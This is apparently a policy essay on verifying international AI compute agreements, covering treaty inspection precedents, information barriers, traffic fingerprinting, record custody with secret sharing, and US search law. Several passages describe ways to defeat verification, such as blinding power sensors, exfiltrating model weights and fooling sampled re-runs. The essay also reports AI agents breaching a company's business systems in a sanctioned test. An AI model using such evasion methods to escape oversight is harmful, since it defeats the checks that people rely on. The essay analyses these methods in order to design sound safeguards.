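A government that won't accept a foreign off switch in its chips might still admit foreign inspectors if it could hide its secrets from them. Weapons treaties already have procedures for this. Under managed access, the host may hide secrets as long as it still shows that it is complying. An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and outputs only a yes or no. Both ideas could work in data centres, but much of the evidence would have to be recorded before the inspectors arrived.

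### Managed access in two weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets rules for the inspections that one member state can demand at a suspicious site in another. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It chooses which gates the inspectors use, and negotiates with them over where they may go and what they may do inside. It can also offer random selective access, which lets the inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter. If one of a site's 20 halls held a forbidden project, inspectors who chose five at random would have a one-in-four chance of entering that hall.

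In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspicion, for instance by lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host may protect national security, but may not use it as a pretext for hiding a violation. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive procedure they find acceptable, and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. No real challenge inspection seems to have tested these rules. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls requesting one "uncharted territory".

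The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material, has a similar rule in its model Additional Protocol of 1997, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026). Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that might help someone build a bomb, and it can name the sensitive places in advance. But the agency must be able to do whatever is necessary for "credible assurance" that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Powerful states can get better terms. The United States, for example, kept the right to decide when and where managed access applies, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021).

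Neither procedure would work unchanged in a data centre. Computers are incidental at a chemical plant, so the host can cover them without hiding the chemicals, but in a data centre they are what the inspectors have come to check. A forbidden model is much easier to remove than a tank of nerve agent. The chemical treaty gives the host at least 12 hours' notice of the site before the team reaches the country, and up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it into the site. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, about 2 terabytes, could be sent out through a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes. Inspectors may watch the exits and check departing vehicles, but they can't search employees, who could carry the weights out on a drive. Even the IAEA's notice period, usually 24 hours but sometimes only two, would be too long.

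### A device that outputs only yes or no

Inspecting nuclear warheads is an extreme version of the problem, because an inspector who could measure a warhead freely might learn how to build one. Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier for warhead inspections in 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a detector that measures gamma radiation from a sealed container and an electronic unit that compares the reading with what the host declared. The unit shows a green or red light and immediately deletes the data.

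The light is the unit's only output, so both sides need another reason to trust it. The two countries therefore designed the unit together and built it from ordinary commercial parts. Before the unit is used, inspectors can ask the host to replace any module, then examine the one removed. Afterwards, they can examine every module except the one that processed the data.

In June 2009 the two countries tested the barrier at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, Britain played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors gave up their phones and watches, went through a metal detector, and took notes on numbered pads that the hosts read afterwards. The barrier confirmed the declared material all four times they used it, and both teams were highly confident at the end that they had met their obligations.

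Even so, the exercise revealed ways to leak secrets and to cheat. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered the hosts' staff, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts realised that individually harmless answers could be sensitive in combination. The inspectors couldn't rule out that a shrouded object concealed stolen material, and some of their seals peeled off the painted walls.

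In a second exercise, in Britain in 2010, the hosts kept too much secret. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), they had instructions to put security first. They withheld the building's plans and wouldn't discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site and no suitable plan for using their detector. The Department of Energy (2017) lists other managed access exercises that the United States and Britain have held, including visits to their own weapons plants at Pantex and Burghfield.

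Engineers tested the barrier on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, but the two governments still described it as a research tool three years later. One unsolved problem was that a green light shows that a container holds the declared kind of material, but not that the material came from a warhead. This problem is easier to address in data centres, because a computer can repeat a declared job and check that it produces the recorded result.

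### Six layers of checks

A country could break an AI agreement in four ways. It could lie about a declared job, declare a forbidden one and hope nobody notices, run an undeclared job in a known data centre, or build a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues argue that a verifier has to check for all four, since a cheating country will choose whichever the verifier checks least well. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four.

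| Layer | Evidence | What the verifier could learn beyond compliance | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Signed records from the chips | Code, data and weights, if the protection fails | Common in some form, but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Much the same, if the analysis leaks | Mostly designs |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw and similar readings | When jobs run, and clues to a model's design | Small laboratory tests |
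| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Anything the employee knows | Could start soon, but depends on staff being willing to talk |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Trade secrets, and who holds them | Could start soon, but staff may lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Whatever they can collect | Anything they can find | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

The three layers that involve people are the most ready because they need no new technology, but they also have the loosest limits on what information gets out. Baker and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers report privately and only on specified subjects, but nobody can delete what an inspector has heard. The technical layers could disclose much less if they worked, but for now a skilled cheat could probably get around them. Kimpson found that an operator could blind a power sensor by running training while the verifier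 was recording permitted work.

Baker and colleagues cite a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used confidential computing to run safety tests in private. This is the closest thing to a real trial so far, but all three participants wanted it to succeed, and a hostile state might not want an inspection to succeed.

### Declaring the chips and the jobs

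A full inspection could have four steps. The host would declare its chips and jobs, a device would record evidence, a computer that both sides trust would analyse it, and that computer would output only the verdict.

Baker and colleagues propose that owners and users of large clusters declare where the clusters are and what ran on them. They define "large" as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so a hospital or student using less than that would have nothing to declare. The record of what ran would include weights, data and code, but it would be stored in protected hardware rather than given to the inspectors.

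The inspectors would learn where the country's biggest data centres are and roughly how powerful they are, which could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent suggests rivals can accept the risk, though a country with a few large data centres has more to lose from each disclosure than a superpower with many bases. The host could also hide a cluster or describe a job falsely, so the later steps are necessary.

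### Recording traffic at the gateway

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would record everything entering or leaving a data centre. It would sit just inside the building, after the point where the host decrypts incoming traffic. For each message, it would do the following:

1. Replace the arbitrary numbers in the message's header, where the host could hide a secret message, with random ones that both sides help to generate.
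2. Even out the timing, since a pattern of delays can also carry a message.
3. Hash the contents and send only the hash to the verifier.
4. Split the light in the outgoing cable, so that the host gets an identical copy of whatever the verifier receives.

The splitter makes the device acceptable to the host because it lets the host recalculate every hash and confirm that nothing else has gone out. Because a splitter is a simple optical part with no software, neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have sabotaged in the factory. No existing inspection method can reliably rule out such sabotage.

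The host keeps the contents until the verifier picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them. As with training steps, checking a random sample of about 3,200 records would very probably expose a host that had falsified one in 1,000. Refusing to hand over the data would also expose the host, and an agreement could treat the refusal as a violation.

The verifier might still use the number of hashes to work out how busy the data centre was. It could also guess short, predictable messages and check those guesses against the hashes.

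The host could still run a forbidden job, because the device only makes it hard to get the results out through the cables. Someone would have to guard the building to stop employees from carrying the results out or installing a hidden transmitter. A host could also use the results without removing them, for instance by having a secret model do research inside the data centre, but it would eventually need to get the findings out. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it, and they estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

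### Checking the evidence in a trusted cluster

The data behind the chosen hashes would go to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides can physically guard. The cluster could take in a lot of information but release very little. It would check that the data matched the hashes, repeat some of the work, as in the sampling method described earlier, and test whether the work complied with the rules. Like the British and Norwegian barrier, it should delete everything afterwards, and neither side should ever take away its storage drives.

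The tests would determine what the inspectors learned. Baker and colleagues suggest that the software could let a test run the model but not read individual weights. They would also let the verifier keep its test questions secret, because a host that knew them could train the model to pass. The host would then have to trust that the verifier wasn't using the questions to learn something else. A thousand yes-or-no answers couldn't reveal a model's weights, which take up trillions of bits, but they could reveal a lot about a company's plans. The agreement should therefore limit the questions, as with zero-knowledge proofs. If human inspectors explored the data freely, they would remember what they saw even after the cluster had deleted it.

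The host could still try to fool the checks with specially designed code, as with any sampled re-run. No one has built a trusted cluster for this purpose, and Baker and colleagues list one among the infrastructure still needed.

A red light would start a dispute, and the host would probably have to reveal more to clear its name. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a sensible procedure for this stage. The host sees the draft report within 20 days of the inspection and can mark information it wants to keep from other countries. The treaty organisation considers these requests but makes the final decision, so the host can't suppress an unwelcome finding by calling it confidential. The IAEA keeps environmental samples anonymous during analysis, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997). Similarly, if several countries shared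 a trusted cluster, its staff could handle jobs without knowing whose they were.

### Users' conversations and military work

Recording hashes puts privacy at risk because the host must keep the data behind every hash for as long as the verifier might ask for it. In a data centre that runs a chatbot, this data would include users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A company that would otherwise have deleted the conversations within days might have to store them for years, during which hackers and its own government could try to get them.

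The verifier could instead choose its sample every day, and the host could then delete the rest. If a service produced 100 million records a day, the host would keep 3,200 of them, or about one in 31,000, plus any earlier messages needed to reproduce the answers. If a suspicion arose later, the verifier could not investigate the deleted records. That is a reasonable trade-off for ordinary chatbot traffic, but the host should keep training records longer, because they are more relevant to most proposed rules and usually contain fewer of users' private messages.

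Military work is harder to accommodate. The US version of the Additional Protocol exempts sites connected with activities of direct national security significance, according to *Additional Protocol*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This exemption does little harm, because the United States is allowed nuclear weapons anyway. In an AI treaty, the same exemption would let any government move a forbidden training run to a military base.

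A better option might be to give each country a fixed number of chips that inspectors never examine. A thousand H100s would take nearly eight years to reach 10^26 operations, so a defence ministry could run what it liked on them without being able to secretly train a frontier model from scratch. Inspectors would need to confirm that the ministry had no other large cluster and couldn't add chips to this one. Larger military jobs would have to go through the trusted cluster, and some governments would refuse to allow that.

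### Inspectors who are also spies

Governments have good reason to suspect inspectors of spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons. Its inspectors wanted to listen to the Iraqi security units hiding the weapons, and *Time* reports that they carried radio scanners from Israel's intelligence agency in their backpacks. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that in January 1999 American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the mission.

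The intercepted messages were valuable beyond disarmament because the units hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. A US official quoted by CBS News denied that any intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used for regime change.

A more serious allegation followed in March. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report of a second American eavesdropping operation, unrelated to banned weapons and unknown to UNSCOM. The White House wouldn't comment directly, and UN leaders denied knowing of it. Press accounts disagreed about which agencies were involved and how, so the full extent of the spying is uncertain, but what officials admitted would be enough to worry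 any host.

Vest and Madsen (1999) argue that these revelations ended UNSCOM. The revelations probably made it harder to revive, but its inspections had already stopped in December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* instead attributes UNSCOM's apparent end to Iraq's refusal to disarm and a split in the Security Council.

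Existing treaties offer some protection against spies on inspection teams. A country can reject individual IAEA inspectors. The chemical treaty bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from the team, although the accuser may send an observer who can contact its embassy throughout. Neither rule would stop an operation like the second one in Iraq, which reportedly didn't require the inspectors to know about it. A host can protect itself better by supplying the equipment, as Torland did, but then the inspectors have to worry that it is rigged. The gateway's splitter eases this problem for one cable by letting the host see what the verifier's equipment receives.

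Intelligence agencies are also the sixth layer of verification described by Baker and colleagues, and they will watch foreign data centres whether or not a treaty mentions them. Inspectors should be able to accept tips from these agencies, as UNSCOM did, but should give them nothing except the published verdict. Inspectors should also refuse any equipment that sends raw data to the government that supplied it.

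## Choosing who holds the records

Even if inspectors take away only a verdict, someone has to keep the records behind it, and every reporting rule creates more records. The same list of customers and chip-hours can be fairly safe with one holder and dangerous with another. Seven kinds of organisation could plausibly hold the records, and each has a serious weakness.

### Seven possible holders

| Holder | What it could do with the records | Who can compel it | A known breach or attempt | Does it compete with those it watches? | Who can hold it to account |
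|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Investigate, fine, tighten the rules | Courts, legislators, the president | Hackers read the US commerce secretary's email in 2023 | No | Courts, legislators, auditors |
| Security agency | Combine them with intercepted messages | Its own government | Some of the NSA's hacking tools leaked in 2016 | No | Mostly secret courts and committees |
| Cloud company | Study its customers' plans | Governments wherever it operates | Hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key in 2023 | Often | Customers, regulators |
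| Chip maker | Estimate demand, favour some buyers | Mainly its home government | Hackers stole Nvidia staff passwords in 2022 | Sometimes | Shareholders, regulators |
| Licensed auditor | Use one client's secrets to advise another | Courts, the licensing body | Deloitte disclosed an email breach in 2017 | Its other clients may | The licensing body |
| Non-profit clearing house | Pass reports to the wrong people | Courts, and funders informally | Depends on its budget for security | No | Its board and funders |
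| International body | Reveal one country's secrets to another | Usually no national court | Russian officers tried to hack the chemical weapons inspectorate in 2018 | Its member states do | Its member states |

These breaches can't show which kind of holder is safest, because victims often don't notice an attack or don't announce it. They do suggest that a reviewer should assume any holder might lose the data.

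A regulator is the obvious choice because it has to act on the records, and courts and legislators can question what it does. A security agency may be better at keeping the records secret, but outsiders can rarely check how it uses them.

Leaving the records with a company protects customers only if the law limits how many records each request can cover. US phone records are a discouraging precedent. Until 2015 the NSA kept its own bulk store of Americans' call records. Congress then left the records with the phone companies and required the agency to request those connected to specific targets. In 2017 the NSA had only 40 targets but still collected about 534 million records, including duplicates, because each request could also cover the target's contacts and those people's contacts.

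Cloud companies also compete with some of the customers they would monitor. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that competition authorities in the United States and Britain have investigated the ties between cloud companies and AI developers. They expect compute oversight to have a limited effect on competition because it would cover so few customers. That may be true of the market as a whole, but those few customers are the most likely to compete with their provider. Nvidia has a similar conflict of interest because it both sells chips and trains AI models.

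### A clearing house and a register

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit, is the best-known American clearing house for reports from internet companies. Federal law requires the companies to send it any apparent child-abuse images they find, though they don't have to search for them. Its staff add what they can, such as a likely location, and pass the reports to police. It received about 36 million reports in 2023.

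The police get reports without direct access to the companies' systems, but companies have an incentive to over-report because they can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to pick out the urgent cases, and that the centre had trouble keeping the engineers it needed to improve its systems.

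A mistaken report can also keep harming someone after an investigation clears them. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's groin to show a doctor a swelling. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account, The New York Times reported in 2022. A compute clearing house should have to send corrections to everyone who received the original report. Being private might not exempt it from the rules for government searches, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was a governmental entity.

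A clearing house for compute could catch a developer that split a job between providers to stay below a threshold. It would need only each customer's name and total compute use from each provider.

The US register of company owners shows how quickly a government can change what it collects. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them, and the Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file. The register was closed to the public, and officials who leaked from it risked up to five years in prison. Reporting began in 2024, and business groups sued. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, more than 99% of the total. The Treasury called the exemption relief for small businesses, while anti-corruption groups said it defeated the purpose of the law.

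The change reduced the intrusion, but millions of companies had already filed. The Treasury also made the change through an interim rule, before taking public comments. Under a loosely worded law, a department could widen a compute register just as fast. The law should therefore limit how far the register can extend and order the deletion of records that companies no longer have to file.

Congress may soon create a register of AI developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office, describes the July version of her bill, which she has since revised. A new Commerce Department official would receive developers' registrations and incident reports, and could shrink the register by raising the compute threshold. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, the register would be public, and developers would have to disclose their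 owners to the department.

### Private auditors or resident officials

The FRONTIER Act would use licensed private auditors to check developers. An auditor can examine detailed records and give the regulator only its conclusions, so the government stores less. But an auditor that depends on its clients for money may be reluctant to criticise them. Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts, earned more from consulting for Enron in 2000 than from auditing it. The July bill would require Congress's audit office to report each year on whether AI auditors remained independent of the companies they checked.

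There are also too few auditors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the auditing at first because no independent private market for it exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says third-party audits would depend on methods nobody has developed. Not everyone trusts the evaluators that do exist. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some have been criticized for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of AI safety research.

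The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November 2026, promising strong government oversight with due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed on 2 December. The evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

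The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require developers to set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest input to measure, so evaluators would probably need access to compute records.

Having an evaluator read those records on the company's own computers has an advantage over reporting, because it doesn't require a second copy in Washington. But an evaluator, like any other official, could later take secrets to a competitor. Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may also grow too sympathetic to it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally reassigns them within seven years.

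A final bill should include a similar rotation rule, a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival, and a list of the records that evaluators may open. For example, someone testing whether a model can help build a weapon doesn't need to read users' conversations. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is long enough to write such rules.

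### What thieves take from central stores

The most relevant warning for a government register is the theft of files from the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015. Hackers used a login stolen from a contractor to take background-check records on 21.5 million people, including the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Many of the victims were applicants for security clearances or their relatives, so records collected to protect government secrets gave a foreign power a list of people who knew them. A register of frontier developers and their key staff could be similarly useful to spies.

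Companies have also lost records through their suppliers. In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents entered through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software and reached salary details and internal messages about advanced models. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that the intrusion also exposed some customers' contact and account details.

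Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers, and the two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic says it cut off access the same day and that the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. That is more reassuring about the most valuable files than about compute records, because customer names, contacts and contracts tend to sit in ordinary sales software, which more people and suppliers can access.

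Spreading the records among providers limits the damage from any one theft. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5% chance of a breach in a year. One central store would lose everything in 5% of years. If ten providers each held a tenth of the records, the expected loss would be the same, and at least one provider would suffer a breach in about 40% of years, but a thief would almost never get the whole collection. A regulator that can't tolerate even a partial loss needs another safeguard.

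### Requiring three of five custodians

The holder can encrypt the records and split the key among several custodians. The usual method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. With five custodians and a threshold of three, any three can recover the key, but two can't learn anything about it.

Suppose the key is the number 7. The software picks a random curve that equals 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x + 2x². It gives each custodian one point on the curve: (1, 12), (2, 21), (3, 34), (4, 51) or (5, 72). Only one curve of this type passes through any three of the points, so any three custodians can work out the curve and find the key, its value at x = 0. Two custodians can draw a curve through their points for every possible key, so they can't tell which key is right. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so the sizes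 of the numbers don't reveal the key.

The records can stay with the cloud company in encrypted form, so the custodians don't need copies. They also shouldn't assemble the whole key, because whoever did so could keep it and decrypt every record later. In threshold decryption, each custodian instead uses its share of the key to do part of the calculation, and three partial results unlock the requested record. Sastry and colleagues suggest a related idea, multiparty control, for preventing risky training runs.

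If each custodian has an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least three shares is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12%, or one year in 860, compared with one year in 20 for a single custodian. The threshold also has to allow for custodians that lose their shares or close down. If each also had a 5% chance of losing its share, the choices would be:

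| Custodians needed, out of five | Chance in a year that a thief gets enough shares | Chance that too few shares survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Three is a sensible compromise when theft and loss are about equally harmful.

The 0.12% figure also assumes that stolen shares become useless at the end of each year. If the shares never changed, a thief could steal one this year and two more later. Over ten years, the chance of getting three would be about 32%, not much lower than the 40% chance of compromising a single custodian. If the custodians replace their shares every year, which they can do without changing the key, the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2%.

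### When the custodians fall together

Custodians are seldom independent of each other, and one attack can breach several. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network software and used it to break into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies, including parts of the Treasury and the Commerce Department. The Treasury and NIST, which is part of Commerce, had been the two key holders for Clipper.

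A shared supplier can cancel the whole benefit of splitting a key. If three of the five custodians used one supplier, and a breach there exposed all three shares, a 5% yearly chance of that breach would raise the total risk from 0.12% to about 5.1%, which is no better than using a single custodian. Even a 1% chance would raise the total to 1.1%.

A supplier can also expose several companies that seem largely unrelated. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a breach at Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Outsiders used information from the breach to guess where Anthropic had put a restricted model online. Meta, another client, paused its contracts with Mercor.

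The custodians also share a weakness in that they all rely on the same encryption. If someone broke it, a thief with a copy of the stored records could read them without the custodians' help. Hashim and colleagues report that the NSA has called for immediate upgrades to cryptography standards after recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Records that must stay secret for many years need the upgrade first, because a thief can copy them now and decrypt them later.

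A court with authority over three custodians can order them all to use their shares on the same day. The chance of this depends on the law, not on the 5% figure. Preventing it would require that no country have authority over more than two of the five custodians, so they would have to come from at least three countries. That might suit a treaty, but Congress is unlikely to let foreign organisations veto an American investigation.

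A national scheme can still ensure that no official controls three custodians. In the United States, the five custodians might be the regulator, a court registry, Congress's audit office, a non-profit and an organisation chosen by the developers. No more than two should use the same supplier to store their shares. The president could pressure the regulator but couldn't simply order the other four to help.

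Each customer's records should also have a separate key, so that the custodians could obey a judge's order to open one company's file without unlocking the others. An investigator who wanted all the files would have to request them all. The custodians could publish how many files they opened each year, without naming the companies, so that legislators would notice if occasional requests became routine.

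## Applying US limits on government access

Custodians who share a key must still use it if a judge orders them to, so customers' privacy also depends on when American law allows such an order. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. The First Amendment protects free speech, including some freedom not to speak. Statutes add rules for cloud companies and for spying on foreigners. No court appears to have ruled on a law requiring compute reports, so lawyers must argue from cases about bank records, hotel registers and child-abuse images.

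### When collecting records is a search

Under the test the Supreme Court has used since the 1960s, officials conduct a search when they intrude where someone expects privacy and society considers that expectation reasonable. They generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause and the warrant describes the search specifically.

Under the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for some of the information they hand to businesses. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips that his bank kept, because he had voluntarily shown them to its staff and taken the risk that the bank would pass them on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline.

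In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to a robbery suspect's phone location records, which police had obtained without a warrant. The Court reasoned that location records reveal far more than bank deposit slips, and that people don't really choose to share them, because phones create them automatically and modern life is hard without a phone. The ruling covered seven or more days of records and left open whether shorter periods are also protected.

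The U.S. Supreme Court removed that time limit in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. In 2019, police in Virginia investigating a credit union robbery got a warrant that required Google to search Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

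Six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count. She wrote that the Fourth Amendment applies whatever the "quality or quantity" of the information. She also denied that Chatrie had given up his privacy by switching the service on, since almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice. She compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

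Justice Neil Gorsuch provided the sixth vote but would abandon both the privacy test and the third-party doctrine. He asked instead whether the government had searched Chatrie's property. He thought the data belonged to Chatrie, whose agreement with Google described it as his information and let him edit, export and delete it.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, with partial support from Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett. He argued that Chatrie, like the bank customer in *Miller*, had voluntarily given his information, in this case his location, to a company that used it for its own business. He also asked why phone locations should get more protection than bank records or Amazon purchases, which can reveal as much about someone's life. Kagan gave no general test for which records are protected, so his question is fair, and it also applies to compute records.

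### Chip-hours, telemetry and content after *Chatrie*

Records of chip-hours look much more like bank records than like records of someone's movements. A company that books 20,000 chips negotiates a price, and the provider has to count the hours to bill it. Lu concluded before the ruling that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect such records. That still seems right, because the Supreme Court didn't overrule *Miller* or *Smith*. Gorsuch's approach would probably lead to the same result, since customers can't edit or delete a provider's billing records.

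How these limits apply to telemetry is less certain. A classifier that reads a chip's power draw once a second collects 86,400 readings a day, 120 times as many as Location History. These readings describe a machine rather than a person, so a court might well treat them as ordinary business records. But a customer could reply that the readings can reveal a model's design, or even hint at a user's age, and that nobody rents a chip to share its power draw. If a court agreed, the government couldn't defend itself by saying it took only five seconds of readings.

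The customer's code, data and weights have the strongest claim to protection. EFF reads *Chatrie* as confirming that the Fourth Amendment covers data from phone apps in general. The law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* more cautiously calls the opinion groundwork for protecting other files. The cautious reading is safer, because the holding covers only location data and the justices were thinking of people with phones, not companies training models. Still, it would be odd to protect a person's photographs in the cloud but not a hospital's scans.

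The U.S. Supreme Court also left open whether the warrant was valid. That question matters for any monitoring scheme that starts with anonymous records and adds names later. For example, a regulator might ask a cloud company for power readings from every large job, pick out the jobs that looked like hidden training, and then ask whose they were. The police in Virginia followed a similar process. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled the second and third steps of the police search unlawful, because officers chose whom to examine more closely without asking a judge. The officers had first requested more data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted.

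The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, must now decide whether each step was lawful. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2024 that the Fourth Amendment prohibits such warrants altogether, as EFF notes. Until the courts agree, a cautious regulator would get a judge's approval before each step.

### Whether encryption strengthens the claim

Courts often protect the contents of locked or opaque containers, and Lu argues that encryption is the digital equivalent of a lock. One federal trial court has compared encrypted files to items in an opaque container. Another held that passwords and encryption supported a laptop owner's claim to privacy, though the owner lost on other grounds. Lu adds that cloud customers' deliberate use of encryption is good evidence that they expect privacy.

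Orin Kerr, a prominent Fourth Amendment scholar, took the opposite view in a 2001 article. He compared encrypting a message to writing it in code or a foreign language, which courts had never treated as creating a right to privacy. On this view, police who lawfully hold an encrypted file don't conduct another search by decrypting it. Lu cites other scholars who reply that anyone can learn a language, whereas only people who hold a key can use it. That difference is real, but it mainly shows that decryption is hard, and it isn't obvious why difficulty should create a constitutional right. Kerr's argument is also limited, because it doesn't address whether the police may take the file in the first place.

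Lu's article appeared in autumn 2025, and *Chatrie* has since made this dispute less important. If stored documents are private because customers reasonably see them as their own, a hospital has the same privacy claim whether or not it encrypted its scans.

### When a cloud company acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so a cloud company can search its servers for its own reasons without violating it. But a company that searches on the government's behalf may count as a government agent, and the amendment would then apply. The Supreme Court has never given a clear test for when a company counts as one. According to Lu, some appeals courts ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government. Others ask whether the company was performing a public function, acting under compulsion or cooperating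 with officials.

Most of the relevant cases involve child-abuse images. Google compares hashes of users' files with hashes of known images and reports the matches. In 2020 the Sixth Circuit ruled, in another case called *United States v. Miller*, that Google was not a government agent, because its legal duty to report such images didn't include a duty to search for them. A year later, in *United States v. Bebris*, the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had its own business reasons for scanning.

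By this reasoning, a cloud company that reports chip-hours from its invoices isn't searching its customers' files. A law that required it to open training data or run a detector on every job would come much closer to compelling a search. The company might cite its acceptable-use policy to argue that the inspections were its own idea, since Amazon and Google already ban illegal and harmful uses. But Lu found no public sign that the leading providers inspect the models their customers train, and a company that started inspecting only when a law took effect would struggle to make that argument.

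Lu thinks the 2024 Commerce proposal would not have turned providers' monitoring into government searches, because it required them to report what they knew without ordering them to look. This underrates the pressure on providers, which could have faced penalties for deliberately avoiding facts. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated some drug tests by private railways as government searches because the government had encouraged them, even though federal rules permitted the tests without requiring them. A cloud customer could argue that the threat of penalties similarly encouraged providers to monitor.

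Appeals courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed. The Ninth Circuit required one in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). The Fifth and Sixth Circuits didn't, and the Sixth reasoned that Google's hash matching was so reliable that the police learned nothing new by opening the file. A telemetry alarm is much weaker evidence than a matching hash, which identifies one known image. The alarm indicates only that a chip's behaviour resembled training, so officials who opened the customer's code would learn a great deal and should expect to need a warrant even in the Sixth Circuit.

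Providers could also use their terms of service to ask customers to consent to searches. Courts disagree about whether accepting such terms counts as consent. In 2020 a California federal court held that a user had consented to Microsoft's scanning by accepting its terms. A New York court had earlier required terms that clearly warned users that the company would help the police. Kerr argues that terms of service shouldn't count as consent at all. *Chatrie* doesn't settle the matter, partly because Google's prompt never mentioned giving data to the government.

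### Demanding records without a warrant

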